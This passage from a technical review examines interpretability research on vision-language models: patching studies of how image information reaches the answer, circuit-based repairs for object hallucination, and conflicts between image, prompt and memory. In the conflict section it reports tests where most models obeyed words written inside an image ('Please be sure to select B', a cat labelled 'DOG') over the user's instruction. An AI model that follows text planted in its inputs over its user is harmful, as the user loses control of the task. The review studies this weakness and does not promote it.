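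The comparison is biased against text because the text patch also overwrites the position where the model generates its answer, while the image patch leaves that position alone. In the text condition, the output layer therefore receives a state that has been through only the first few layers. This is essentially the logit lens applied to an early layer, which often gives nonsense, so the output would probably collapse however the model processed images. A fairer test would overwrite only the words of the question.

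The image result has two possible explanations. The early image states may already be usable by the last layers, or the last layers may hardly read the image positions because the information has already moved elsewhere. Inserting early states from an image with a different number of objects would help distinguish the two. If the answer changed to the new number, the last layers would have to be reading the image positions.

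Shanbhag and colleagues also found that image states at neighbouring layers were very similar, with cosine similarity falling to about 0.91 in the later layers. Small changes can still add up, because a similarity of 0.91 is a turn of about 24 degrees, and four such turns in the same direction would make the first and last states roughly perpendicular.

In another test, switching off the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image lowered the share of captions that another model judged accurate from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. Other heads may have taken over on the questions, or the model may have answered many of them from the wording alone.

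The two patching studies seem to conflict, since back-patching helps only if image states change in useful ways with depth. But both results would make sense if the model makes little use of late layers' changes to the image positions. Undoing those changes would then do little harm, and moving them to an earlier layer could help.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Whether a late change matters depends on how information gets from the image to the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes. On the direct route, information moves straight from the visual tokens to the last position. On the text-mediated route, it moves first to the positions of the question's words and from there to the last position.

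Salazar and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on recognising objects, describing where one object is relative to another, and locating a single object in the image. The test images were simple coloured shapes and more natural scenes, mostly photographs. Each test used a pair of images for which the same question had different correct answers. To create these pairs, they changed or moved one of the coloured shapes, and they flipped many of the natural scenes horizontally to swap left and right.

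Suppose the first image shows a circle and the second a triangle. The researchers ran the model on the circle but replaced the states at the question's words with those from the triangle run. An answer of "triangle" meant the model was relying on information held at the question's words, while "circle" meant it was drawing directly on the image. The third column below shows how often the answer matched the inserted question states. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers blocked attention along each route in a separate experiment.

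| Task | Images | Answers that matched the inserted question states | Last position blocked from reading the image | Question blocked from reading the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations | Shapes | 98.0% | 0 | −10.5 |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location | Shapes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Location | Natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

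The model used the direct route for recognition and the question positions for spatial relations. The route for locating a single object depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a natural scene, the model may have to find the object among distractors before describing its position.

The prompt's format could also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible shapes, recognition relied much more on the question positions, although accuracy was 100% with or without the list. Rewording the question without listing the shapes didn't change the main route.

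Patching showed that the last position normally reads the image directly, but blocking its attention to the image barely reduced recognition. The model could evidently switch to the other route, through the question. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by giving the model a noise image and inserting question states from a run on the real one. It still recognised 100% of the shapes and 81.9% of the objects in natural images. Researchers who used only noise images could therefore mistake a backup route for the normal one. Earlier studies that blocked attention had reached conflicting conclusions about which route these models use. Salazar and colleagues argue that such tests show what a model can do without a route, which may differ from what it normally does.

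The choice of measure can be misleading here too. When the model had to locate a shape in the noise-image test, the question states restored only 8% of the correct answer's probability, yet accuracy was 100%. The model's first choice was almost always "center", which wasn't a permitted answer, but it always ranked the correct answer highest among the permitted ones.

The main route for each task was the same in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. InternVL3.5-4B showed a similar pattern, while LLaVA-1.5-7B also used the question positions to locate shapes. Patching suggested that LLaVA recognised shapes by the direct route, but blocking the flow of information from the image to the question cut its accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. The direct route therefore wasn't enough for LLaVA when the other route was blocked.

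### Does the image arrive too late?

Late processing probably explains part of the performance gap, because back-patching changes only the timing of image states and raised accuracy in three models. Timing should matter most on the route where the question's tokens take in image information in the middle layers, since improvements to the image states after that point come too late for them. On the other route, the last position takes information directly from the image and can still benefit from those improvements.

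The size of the gains doesn't clearly follow that pattern. Back-patching added only 0.6 to 4.0 points on naming a colour by position, although this task resembles the spatial tasks that use the question positions. On factual recall, which starts with recognising a person or landmark, it added 0.3 to 2.4 points. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough.

Factual recall is also a problem for the simplest version of the explanation. Shanbhag and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that models identify what an image shows only after the early layers that recall facts. If late identification were the only difficulty, moving the representation of the identified person or landmark to an earlier layer should help a lot. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may also need better processing at the query positions to identify the subject.

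A general delay, like a fixed gap between representations, can't by itself explain why a model's answers from image and text differ on some questions but not others. The delay would have to vary, for instance because some images take more layers to reach a usable form. If so, the layer at which an image becomes similar to its text equivalent should predict which questions the model gets right only from text, and back-patching should correct mainly the image-based answers to those questions. Nikankin and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show which answers back-patching corrected or made wrong.

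Salazar and colleagues kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both images. This makes the patching results easier to interpret, but they describe only how the model succeeds. A wrong answer might occur because information never left the image positions or because a later step processed it incorrectly.

When a model answers a question correctly from typed content but incorrectly from an image of it, researchers could use patching to study the disagreement. They would copy the states at the question's words from the typed run into the image run, one layer at a time. The question is the same in both runs, so its positions can be matched even though the image and text positions can't. If only patches from the middle layers onwards restored the correct answer, the image run's question states probably lacked, by that point, something that the typed version supplied. The copied states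 might also contain the finished answer, so the earliest layer that worked would be the most informative.

All three studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because patching requires access to a model's activations. They mostly tested short answers to simple questions, with no written working. A delay should matter most in that setting, because the model has to finish all its processing before it produces the answer. A model that first describes the image in writing can process that text from the first layer onwards. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues' two-step transcription helped Qwen3-VL-8B so much, although the extra written working may explain the improvement equally well.

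## Tracing a hallucinated object to parts of the model

Suppose a photograph shows a dining table with no chairs, and a model asked "Is there a chair in the image?" answers "Yes". Researchers can use activation patching to look for the layers and components that contributed to this answer. They can then alter those components and check whether the model still answers "Yes".

A repair that targets a specific part of the model can reveal more than a benchmark gain alone, because it comes with a prediction about where a change should help and where it shouldn't. But so far, different studies point to different parts of the network, and some repairs seem to work largely by making models less likely to answer "Yes".

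### Following an object that is really there

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, studied how LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat recognise objects. They asked the models about objects that were present in 500 COCO photographs. They then added random noise to the whole image, which made "Yes" less likely, and measured how much of the lost probability returned when they patched in clean activations.

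Each test restored one kind of activation at one layer for one group of tokens. The groups separated the visual tokens that showed the object from those before and after them. They also separated the object's name in the question from the surrounding text and from the last position, where the model answers.

Attention had the strongest effect at the last position in the middle layers. Around layer 15 of 32, that position began to attend much more to the object's visual tokens and to its name. The feed-forward blocks mattered first at the object's visual tokens, then at its name in the middle layers, and finally at the last position in the deeper layers. Information about a chair that is actually in the picture therefore seems to pass from the visual tokens to the word "chair" and then to the answer.

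This describes how a model reaches a correct "Yes", which may not be how it comes to report a chair that isn't in the image. The measure also counts any rise in "Yes" as recovery, so a component that pushes the model towards "Yes" whatever the image shows would look important. Repeating the test with absent objects would expose such a component, because restoring it would raise "Yes" for those objects too.

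Li and colleagues used their results to design a repair. At the last position, they take the attention and feed-forward outputs from the three layers with the strongest effects, add scaled copies to later layers, and rescale each resulting vector to its original length. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%. The captions were slightly longer and covered slightly more of the real objects, so the model didn't improve by saying less. The repair added only about 1% to the time per token.

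The repair raised accuracy on the adversarial split of POPE from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers repaired only the first ten layers and 80.4% when they repaired only the last ten, which supports the focus on the middle layers. The finer detail of the tracing contributed much less. Accuracy fell by only 0.75 points when they stopped weighting each layer by its measured effect, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points when they left out either attention or the feed-forward blocks.

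The starting score of 79.0% is also low. Yin and colleagues got 83.6% from the same model on the same split with greedy decoding, and measured from that score, the gain would be 1.6 points instead of 6.2. The two studies may have used different prompts, but 79.0% looks much more like a score from sampling than from greedy decoding.

Results on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, are less clear. POPE accuracy rose by about half a point. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 24.8% to 14.2%, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Captions that name fewer objects would produce the same pattern, and Li and colleagues don't report caption length for this model.

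### Two pathways with opposed roles

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* studies false answers directly. The researchers gave 1,000 adversarial POPE questions to each of five models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3 families. They added noise to the visual tokens, restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the answer towards the correct one.

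They then compared questions about absent objects that a model had correctly answered "No" with those it had wrongly answered "Yes". They assigned a block to a "visual grounding pathway" if restoring it helped the correct answer more in the first group, and to a "hallucination pathway" if it helped more in the second. Together, the pathways contained 26 to 48 blocks per model. Grounding blocks were mostly in the middle and later layers, while hallucination blocks were mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network.

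The name "hallucination pathway" is misleading, because by this definition its blocks favour the correct answer more when the model hallucinates than when it is right. Likewise, in a logit lens test, the pathway's layers moved the provisional answer towards the correct "No" on hallucinated answers in all five models, and away from "No" on correct answers in four of the five. These layers seem to push against whichever answer the model is about to give.

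The paper's main finding about the grounding pathway is that its blocks support the correct answer when the model is right and the false one when it hallucinates. But the restored activations come from the clean run, and on the questions where the model hallucinated, it had answered "Yes" to the missing chair in that run. Any block that carries the model's answer should therefore push towards "Yes" on those questions. The finding shows that these blocks carry the answer, but it doesn't explain why the answer was wrong.

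### What suppression does to correct answers

The researchers next weakened the hallucination pathway, in most models by halving the output of its blocks. False "Yes" answers fell by 40–76%, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. The correct "Yes" rates below are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming POPE's usual even split between questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No".

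| Model | False "Yes" before | False "Yes" after | Correct "Yes" before (calculated) | Correct "Yes" after (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 4.0% | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% | 4.4% | 88.0% | 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% | 5.6% | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% | 9.0% | 91.5% | 84.6% |

In every model, correct "Yes" answers fell by at least as many percentage points as false ones. Llama-3.2-Vision stopped reporting many absent chairs, but it also stopped reporting about as many real ones, so accuracy barely changed. This is the reverse of what visual contrastive decoding did to LLaVA-1.5. Subtracting a constant from the "Yes" logit might work just as well.

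The choice of blocks mattered, since weakening the same number of random blocks slightly increased false "Yes" answers in the three models where this was tested. Completely switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models, and four of them answered "No" to every question.

Partially weakening the grounding pathway gave a result that fits the two pathways' opposed roles less well. On a set of 100 questions, halving the pathway's output in InternVL3-14B cut false "Yes" answers from ten to four but also removed four correct ones. This was a better tradeoff than weakening the hallucination pathway in the same model, although the sample is very small.

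*Dual-Pathway Circuits* also reports that the repair carried over to the AMBER benchmark. Three models made 36–47% fewer errors about relations between objects, while errors about attributes hardly changed in most models. The researchers conclude that attribute errors come from partly different circuits. But the correct answer to every AMBER question they used was "No", so a greater tendency to say "No" could only reduce errors. Attribute errors might have remained because the models were more confident in those answers.

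### Models that turn images into codes

In models with discrete image tokens, such as Emu3, an encoder produces a vector for each patch, and vector quantisation replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A small change in the image can therefore switch a patch to an unrelated code.

Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, noticed that many of these models lean heavily towards one answer. On POPE, VILA-U said "Yes" 81% of the time and Chameleon 22%. They propose that the cause is a route in the first attention layer, layer 0, which carries a faulty signal from the visual tokens into the rest of the backbone. A model has to pass three gates to count as having this circuit:

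- **An early disturbance that lasts.** When the researchers corrupt the image, the hidden states have to change by at least 40% of their length within the first eight layers, and by at least 40% somewhere from layer 12 onwards.
- **Attention to the image.** The last position of the prompt has to direct enough attention to the visual tokens. For some architectures this counts only layer 0, and for others it counts the first eight layers together.
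- **Unstable codes.** After noise, more than 80% of the visual inputs have to lie closer to a code from another example than to their own.

Ten of the 25 models passed, including five that Hegde and colleagues built. They say they did not fit the 40% threshold to the results, but it was the only value they tried that produced this set of ten. At 35% one more model passed, and at 45% one fewer did.

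Six of the 15 rejected models, including LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, have no published gate measurements. This weakens the claim that models with ordinary projectors lack the circuit. The gates also don't show whether layer 0 affects the answer, so the researchers tested this by ablation, setting the layer's attention output to zero.

### Swapping the projector

To test whether quantisation causes the circuit, Hegde and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.6 two new projectors and trained each for 2,000 steps on the same 50,000 captions. One used a codebook followed by a linear map, while the control used a small two-layer network without a codebook. The vision encoder and language backbone stayed frozen.

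The version with a codebook passed all three gates. It answered "Yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions, and removing layer-0 attention cut that share to 14.1%. The control failed the first gate, and the same removal lowered its "Yes" share only from 13.7% to 8.7%.

This contrast is hard to interpret because neither version could do the task. Their POPE accuracies were 53.0% and 50.1%, compared with 86.0% for the original LLaVA-1.6. The "Yes" shares therefore mostly show which answer a model gives when it can barely use the image. The control also replaced a linear map with a nonlinear network, so quantisation wasn't the only difference.

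Changing the size of the codebook gave inconsistent results too. With 1,024 entries, removing layer-0 attention changed the "Yes" share by half a point. Removing it raised the share by 13 points with 4,096 entries, but lowered it by 71 with 16,384 and by 23 with 65,536. Hegde and colleagues say they can't explain the reversal at 4,096.

They also tried to undo the effect by training an ordinary projector for VILA-U. After 2,000 steps, the early disturbance remained and the "Yes" share had risen to 99.2%. They conclude that the circuit is in the backbone's weights, yet in the LLaVA experiment they had produced it without changing the backbone. To explain this, they say that the backbone already attends to the image at layer 0 and quantisation adds the faulty signal. That fits the LLaVA experiment, but it doesn't explain why the signal remained in VILA-U without the codebook.

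### When a model stops answering

A repair can appear to reduce hallucination because the model has stopped giving usable answers. When Hegde and colleagues removed layer-0 attention from Anole, its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 50.2% to 65.8%, but its replies to open-ended prompts contained only whitespace. Lumina-mGPT, which almost never answers "Yes", scores 66.3% on the same questions, so Anole's new score is about what a model would get by always answering "No". Liquid's share of "Yes" answers on POPE fell from 78% to zero, and its open-ended replies were also empty.

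To catch this, the researchers calculate the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits for every POPE question, before and after the repair. They apply two conditions:

1. Among questions about present objects, and separately among those about absent ones, the spread of the gaps must stay above a third of its original size. A smaller spread means the model now responds almost identically to every question.
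2. The average gap for present objects must exceed the average for absent ones by more than 0.5. Otherwise the model hardly distinguishes them.

VILA-U passed this check, while Anole and Liquid failed, and the researchers excluded both as evidence that the repair reduces hallucination.

The check can't detect a uniform shift towards "No". Subtracting 3 from every gap would leave the spread and the difference between the averages unchanged, even if the model then answered "No" for every chair. The share of correct "Yes" answers is still needed to rule that out.

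### Fewer false chairs in captions

The best evidence for the layer-0 repair comes from VILA-U, whose accuracy on POPE rose from 61.9% to 66.1%. The repaired model still wrongly answered "Yes" for about 56% of absent objects, down from about 69%. Its correct "Yes" answers also fell, from about 93% of present objects to 89% (all four rates are calculated from the published scores).

The effect again depended on the layer. Removing attention at layer 1 raised accuracy by 11.6 points, but removing it at layer 2 lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, and removing it at layers 8 and 16 had no effect. Reducing the layer-0 output to a quarter raised accuracy by 12.3 points, more than removing it altogether did.

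Hegde and colleagues compared the repair with VCD and with DoLA, which contrasts the model's final logits with those from an earlier layer. The best of the 20 DoLA settings they tried reached 79.4% on POPE, well above any of their own repairs. The ranking differed for captions of 500 COCO photographs.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned | Real objects covered | Average length |
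|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.8% | 10.3% | 58.5% | 158 |
| Layer-0 attention removed | 17.6% | 7.1% | 51.6% | 78 |
| VCD | 20.6% | 10.7% | 43.9% | 84 |
| DoLA | 31.8% | 9.9% | 55.4% | 156 |

Removing layer-0 attention reduced the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image by 31%, but it also halved the length of the captions. When the researchers shortened each original caption to the length of the one produced without layer-0 attention, the share fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. Shorter captions therefore explain about a quarter of the improvement. Allowing for uncertainty from the choice of images, the total reduction was probably between 0.8 and 5.4 percentage points.

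The comparison with DoLA and VCD is less convincing because the researchers chose the settings for those two methods using yes/no questions. Other settings might have worked better for captions.

The repair reduced false mentions across all objects from 310 to 192, and false mentions of chairs from 34 to 8. But it increased false mentions of some typical objects, from 20 to 43 for dining tables and from 8 to 25 for sports balls.

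The improvement was concentrated in the worst captions. The 76 images whose captions named at least two false objects had 1.6 fewer on average, while the others hardly changed. Hegde and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit acts where hallucination occurs. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since an unusually bad caption will often improve after any change to the model.

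### Cutting the text route inside a head

A repair can also target part of an attention head. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, start from the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum over token positions. It can therefore be split exactly into an image part and a text part:

$$o = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_j v_j$$

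Here $a_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector it copies from there. Attention alone doesn't show whether the image influenced the answer. If a head divides its attention equally between two visual tokens, and one pushes towards "Yes" as strongly as the other pushes towards "No", the image has no net effect through that head.

Cheng and colleagues instead use gradients to estimate how much each part raises or lowers the answer's score. Suppose that, for the missing chair, a head's image part lowers the score of "Yes" by 0.1 and its text part raises it by 0.3. The two parts conflict, and the image accounts for 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, of the head's total influence. Among heads with this kind of conflict, the method picks those with the lowest image share and reduces their text part to between zero and half its strength. It weakens the text part more gently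 in heads with the opposite conflict, where the image supports the answer and the text opposes it. The method repeats these steps for every token.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions improved about as much as with Li and colleagues' repair. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, and coverage of real objects stayed about the same. But each token took 2.27 times as long to generate, and the method needs access to the model's activations and gradients. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the method can make descriptions less rich and won't help when the image and text parts share an error.

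The POPE results are harder to trust. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.7%, but the scores for the rival methods and for the baselines, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, are identical to Li and colleagues'. The researchers probably reused published figures instead of running these comparisons. They say they used greedy decoding, for which Yin and colleagues' scores average 85.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the real gain may be closer to two points. In three of the nine combinations of model and split, the reported accuracy and F1 also can't both be right if half the correct answers were "Yes". For example, an accuracy of 91.45% requires an F1 of at least 90.6%, but the reported F1 is 89.23%.

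An ablation raises doubts about the proposed cause. Cheng and colleagues say the hallmark of hallucination is heads in which the text favours an answer and the image opposes it. When they left those heads alone and weakened the text only in heads where it opposes an answer the image favours, average POPE accuracy was 87.3%, 0.4 points below the full method. On a yes/no question, weakening text that opposes "Yes" makes "Yes" more likely, which is the reverse of what weakening text that favours it does. If each half of the method gives almost the whole gain, cutting off a language prior that favours the chair can't be the main explanation for that gain.

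The text part of a head can contain visual information as well as the language prior. Salazar and colleagues found that information about where objects are often moves from the image to the question's words before it reaches the answer. Weakening the text part could therefore remove visual evidence too.

### Do the studies find the same cause?

The studies agree best on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Li and colleagues found the strongest attention effect around the middle of the network, and Cheng and colleagues got their best POPE result by intervening in layers 8–19 of 32. Neither result shows that hallucinated objects arise in the middle layers, because the first concerns real objects and the second comes from choosing the range of layers that gave the highest accuracy.

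A model's architecture clearly affects which parts contribute to hallucination. Removing layer-0 attention helped VILA-U and barely affected LLaVA-1.6, but it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 34.3 points. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, the importance of individual layers was at most weakly correlated between models, and the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 were no more alike than models from different families. The paper argues that all five models still share the same broad layout, partly because a statistical test found no significant differences, but with so few blocks per model, the test could easily have missed some.

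The type of question and the patching method differ between the studies too:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Where they found the main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Clean and noisy images, for objects that were present | Middle-layer attention at the last position |
| *Dual-Pathway Circuits* | False "Yes" answers and correct "No" answers | Opposed sets of blocks across the network |
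| Hegde and colleagues | Clean images and noisy or swapped ones, then ablation | Attention in layers 0 and 1 of models with image codes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Image and text parts of each head | Middle-layer heads in which the two parts conflict |

Differences between these results could therefore come from the methods as easily as from the models. A fairer comparison would use one model and pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the chair is there. Researchers could then check whether the methods pick out the same components, and whether those components respond to the chair or push the model towards "Yes" even when the chair is absent. Hallucinations that start with a false statement in the prompt would need separate tests, since they may involve other attention heads.

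The repairs still provide evidence that a benchmark gain alone can't, because they show that disturbing an arbitrary part of the model isn't enough. Li and colleagues' repair failed in the early layers, weakening random blocks didn't help in *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, and removing attention one layer further on made VILA-U worse. But a component that favours "Yes" for every object would pass all of these tests, so the repair also has to work better than subtracting a constant from the "Yes" logit. This applies even to VILA-U, where false "Yes" answers fell three times as much as correct ones, because subtracting a constant could have the same effect if the model was less sure of its "Yes" answers about absent objects.

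## Explaining which source wins when image and text conflict

Unlike "Is there a chair in the image?", the question "What colour is the chair?" implies that there is one. If the photograph shows no chair, the model has to contradict the user to answer correctly. Several studies have looked for the attention heads that settle such conflicts, and their results seem to disagree. In some, the model follows a false statement in the prompt over the image, while in others it follows the image even when the user asks the model to ignore it.

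Part of the confusion comes from using "text" for a false claim in the prompt, a fact the model learned in training, and a passage supplied as evidence. These need separate test items:

- **Image against prompt.** A photograph shows three mugs, and the prompt is "Describe the four mugs in the image."
- **Image against memory.** A photograph shows a blue strawberry, and the question is what colour it is. Training taught the model that strawberries are red, but the prompt doesn't name a colour.
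- **Passage against memory.** A passage states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model remembers Canberra. The user supplies the passage once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words, so only the form changes.

Each item also needs to be tested without the conflict. The model has to count three mugs when asked neutrally, answer "red" when asked about strawberries in general, and answer "Canberra" without the passage. Otherwise, a wrong answer might be an ordinary mistake that happens to match one of the sources.

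### A cat labelled "DOG"

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it. The researchers asked each model to name the animal it saw, 50 times in English and 50 times in Chinese. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, said "Dog" every time. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, said "Cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese.

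The word was part of the picture, so both the cat and its label reached the model through the vision encoder. The item therefore tests a conflict within the image, not one between the image and separate text. Because it uses a single drawing, asking about it 50 times shows how stable a model's answer is, but not how often models follow a label over a picture in general. Zheng and colleagues add that the drawing has few visual details and that a more realistic picture might change some models' answers.

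Their main text says that visual cues consistently override textual instructions, which sounds like the opposite claim. Another of their items suggests how both can be true. An image showed four buttons and the words "Please be sure to select B", while the instruction was to pick a button at random. Most models picked B most of the time. In both items, models followed the words inside the image, over the drawing in the first and over the instruction in the second. The cat item would test image against prompt only if the label were removed from the drawing and the false claim were typed in the prompt.

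### The same passage, typed and pictured

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tests whether 13 models follow a supplied passage or their own memory when the two conflict. The researchers asked each question five times without a passage and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of black text on white, and asked three more times. A model counted as following the passage only if all three replies gave the passage's answer. When a model's remembered answer was wrong, the researchers contradicted it with a correct passage, so not all the passages were false.

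If $E_I$ is the share of pictured passages that a model follows and $E_T$ the share of typed ones, their main score is

$$G = \frac{E_I - E_T}{E_I + E_T} \times 100$$

A positive score means the model follows pictures more. The paper also gives the plain differences, so readers can recover both rates. The table shows them for five models. ConflictQA uses passages that a language model wrote to support the other answer, while NQ-Swap takes real passages and replaces only the name that answers the question.

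| Model | ConflictQA, typed | ConflictQA, pictured | NQ-Swap, typed | NQ-Swap, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 92% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than twice as likely to follow a ConflictQA passage when it was presented as an image rather than as text. LLaVA-v1.6-7B followed text passages more often, and GPT-4o followed images more often on one dataset and text more often on the other. For seven of the ten open models, the rates for image and text passages on ConflictQA differed by less than 4 points. The study did not measure how much rewording a text passage changes these rates, so gaps that small may be unrelated to the format.

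Misreading doesn't explain the larger gaps. Three open models, including LLaVA-v1.6-7B, transcribed the pictures almost perfectly, scoring 98 to 100 out of 100 for overlap with the original text. So LLaVA could read the pictured NQ-Swap passages, even though it followed them only half as often as typed ones. No transcription scores are reported for Claude, but misreading would make a model follow pictures less than typed text, and Claude followed them more. Its training may have taught it to reject false typed claims in a way that carries over poorly to pictures.

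How a model divides up an image also seems to matter. When the researchers prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's images LLaVA's way, its score on NQ-Swap fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's own −34.9. Preparing LLaVA's images Qwen's way raised LLaVA's score only to −30.9. The researchers didn't repeat the transcription test after resizing and dividing the images, so Qwen's score may have fallen simply because it could no longer read the text as well.

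They also gave models a typed passage and a picture of another passage together, which contradicted each other and the model's memory. Many models followed whichever came last. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-8B scored −93 (favoring the typed passage) when the picture came first and +59 (favoring the picture) when the typed passage came first. Eight of the 13 models switched preference when the order changed, while both LLaVA models preferred the typed passage either way. Some of the individual figures are unreliable. For NQ-Swap with the picture first, one of the paper's tables shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferring the picture and another shows it preferring the text.

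### Heads that copy a false number

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the image or the prompt when the prompt overstates the number of objects in a picture. They kept only images that a model counted correctly when asked "How many?", then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the image contained. With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true count, and most of their errors came when the prompt was off by one. With more than four, they increasingly accepted the false number, in up to 80–90% of replies, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

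The models were also less confident in their own count when there were five or more objects. Across individual images, the correlation between a model's probabilities on the neutral question and its acceptance of the false number was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Uncertainty about the image therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but much more in some models than in others.

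To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues replaced each head's output in turn with its average and counted how many replies switched to the true number. They then replaced the outputs of the heads that switched the most replies together, using three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of heads chosen at random from the same layers.

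| Model | False count: intact | False count: random heads ablated | False count: selected heads ablated | True count: intact | True count: selected heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

The rise in true counts matters as much as the fall in false ones, because a damaged model might also stop repeating the prompt's number but give no number or a different wrong one. These models mostly returned to the count they had given when asked neutrally. Ablating the same heads also changed the models' answers about colour, even though the researchers hadn't used colours to find the heads. Given prompts like "Describe the purple banana", LLaVA-OneVision accepted the false colour 99% of the time before the ablation and 5% after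 it. For Janus-Pro, the rate fell from 85% to 45%.

Many of the heads are in the first layer of the backbone, which reads the input before any other layer has processed it. These heads have had little chance to compare the prompt with the image, so they probably copy the prompt's number whether or not it is true. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share their two most influential heads and five of their top ten. The two models have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, Qwen2, which suggests that the copying comes from the language model.

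The models can do some copying without these heads. When asked to repeat a sentence if an image contained a certain object, they still did so 96–100% of the time after the ablation.

### Heads for and against a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for heads that resist a false claim as well as heads that spread it. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa and the question assumes that it is a dog. They ran each of five open models on a question with a false premise and on a neutral question about the same image. They then copied one head's activation from the neutral run into the false-premise run. The head's score is

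$$I_h = L_{\text{false premise}} - L_{\text{patched}} \qquad L = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

If replacing a head's activation with its neutral activation lowers $L$ from 2 to 1.7, the head scores 0.3, which means its original activation favored "dog". Jiang and colleagues call this a driving head. If $L$ rises to 2.2 instead, the head scores −0.2 and is a resisting head. They call the method path patching, but it is ordinary activation patching of single heads because they don't confine the change to one path.

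They then switched off groups of heads and checked the models' replies to 500 other questions. Without the driving heads, the models accepted fewer false premises, and without the resisting heads they accepted more. Switching off random heads changed little. The size of the effect varied a good deal:

| Model | Accepted false objects | After driving heads were switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% |
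| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% |

Switching off the heads left more than half of the errors in every model. But it also reduced errors on questions that weren't used to find the heads. These included questions about attributes and relations, and a separate benchmark in which an object in the text had been swapped.

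The imbalance in the paper's title is that the driving scores totaled on average 1.51 times as much as the resisting scores, and the resisting effect was concentrated in fewer heads. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the model follows the false premise over the image. But a larger driving total is close to inevitable. A false premise makes the false answer more likely, and if the heads' effects simply added up to that change, the driving scores would have to outweigh the resisting ones. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the fact that the premise has an effect.

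A classifier trained on the resisting heads' activations could tell false-premise questions from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.89–0.95, and the researchers used it to switch off driving heads only when it detected a conflict. The classifier's accuracy might mean that the model's activations encode the contradiction even when its answer is wrong. But the two kinds of question also differ in wording, which may be part of what the classifier detects.

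### When the image contradicts memory

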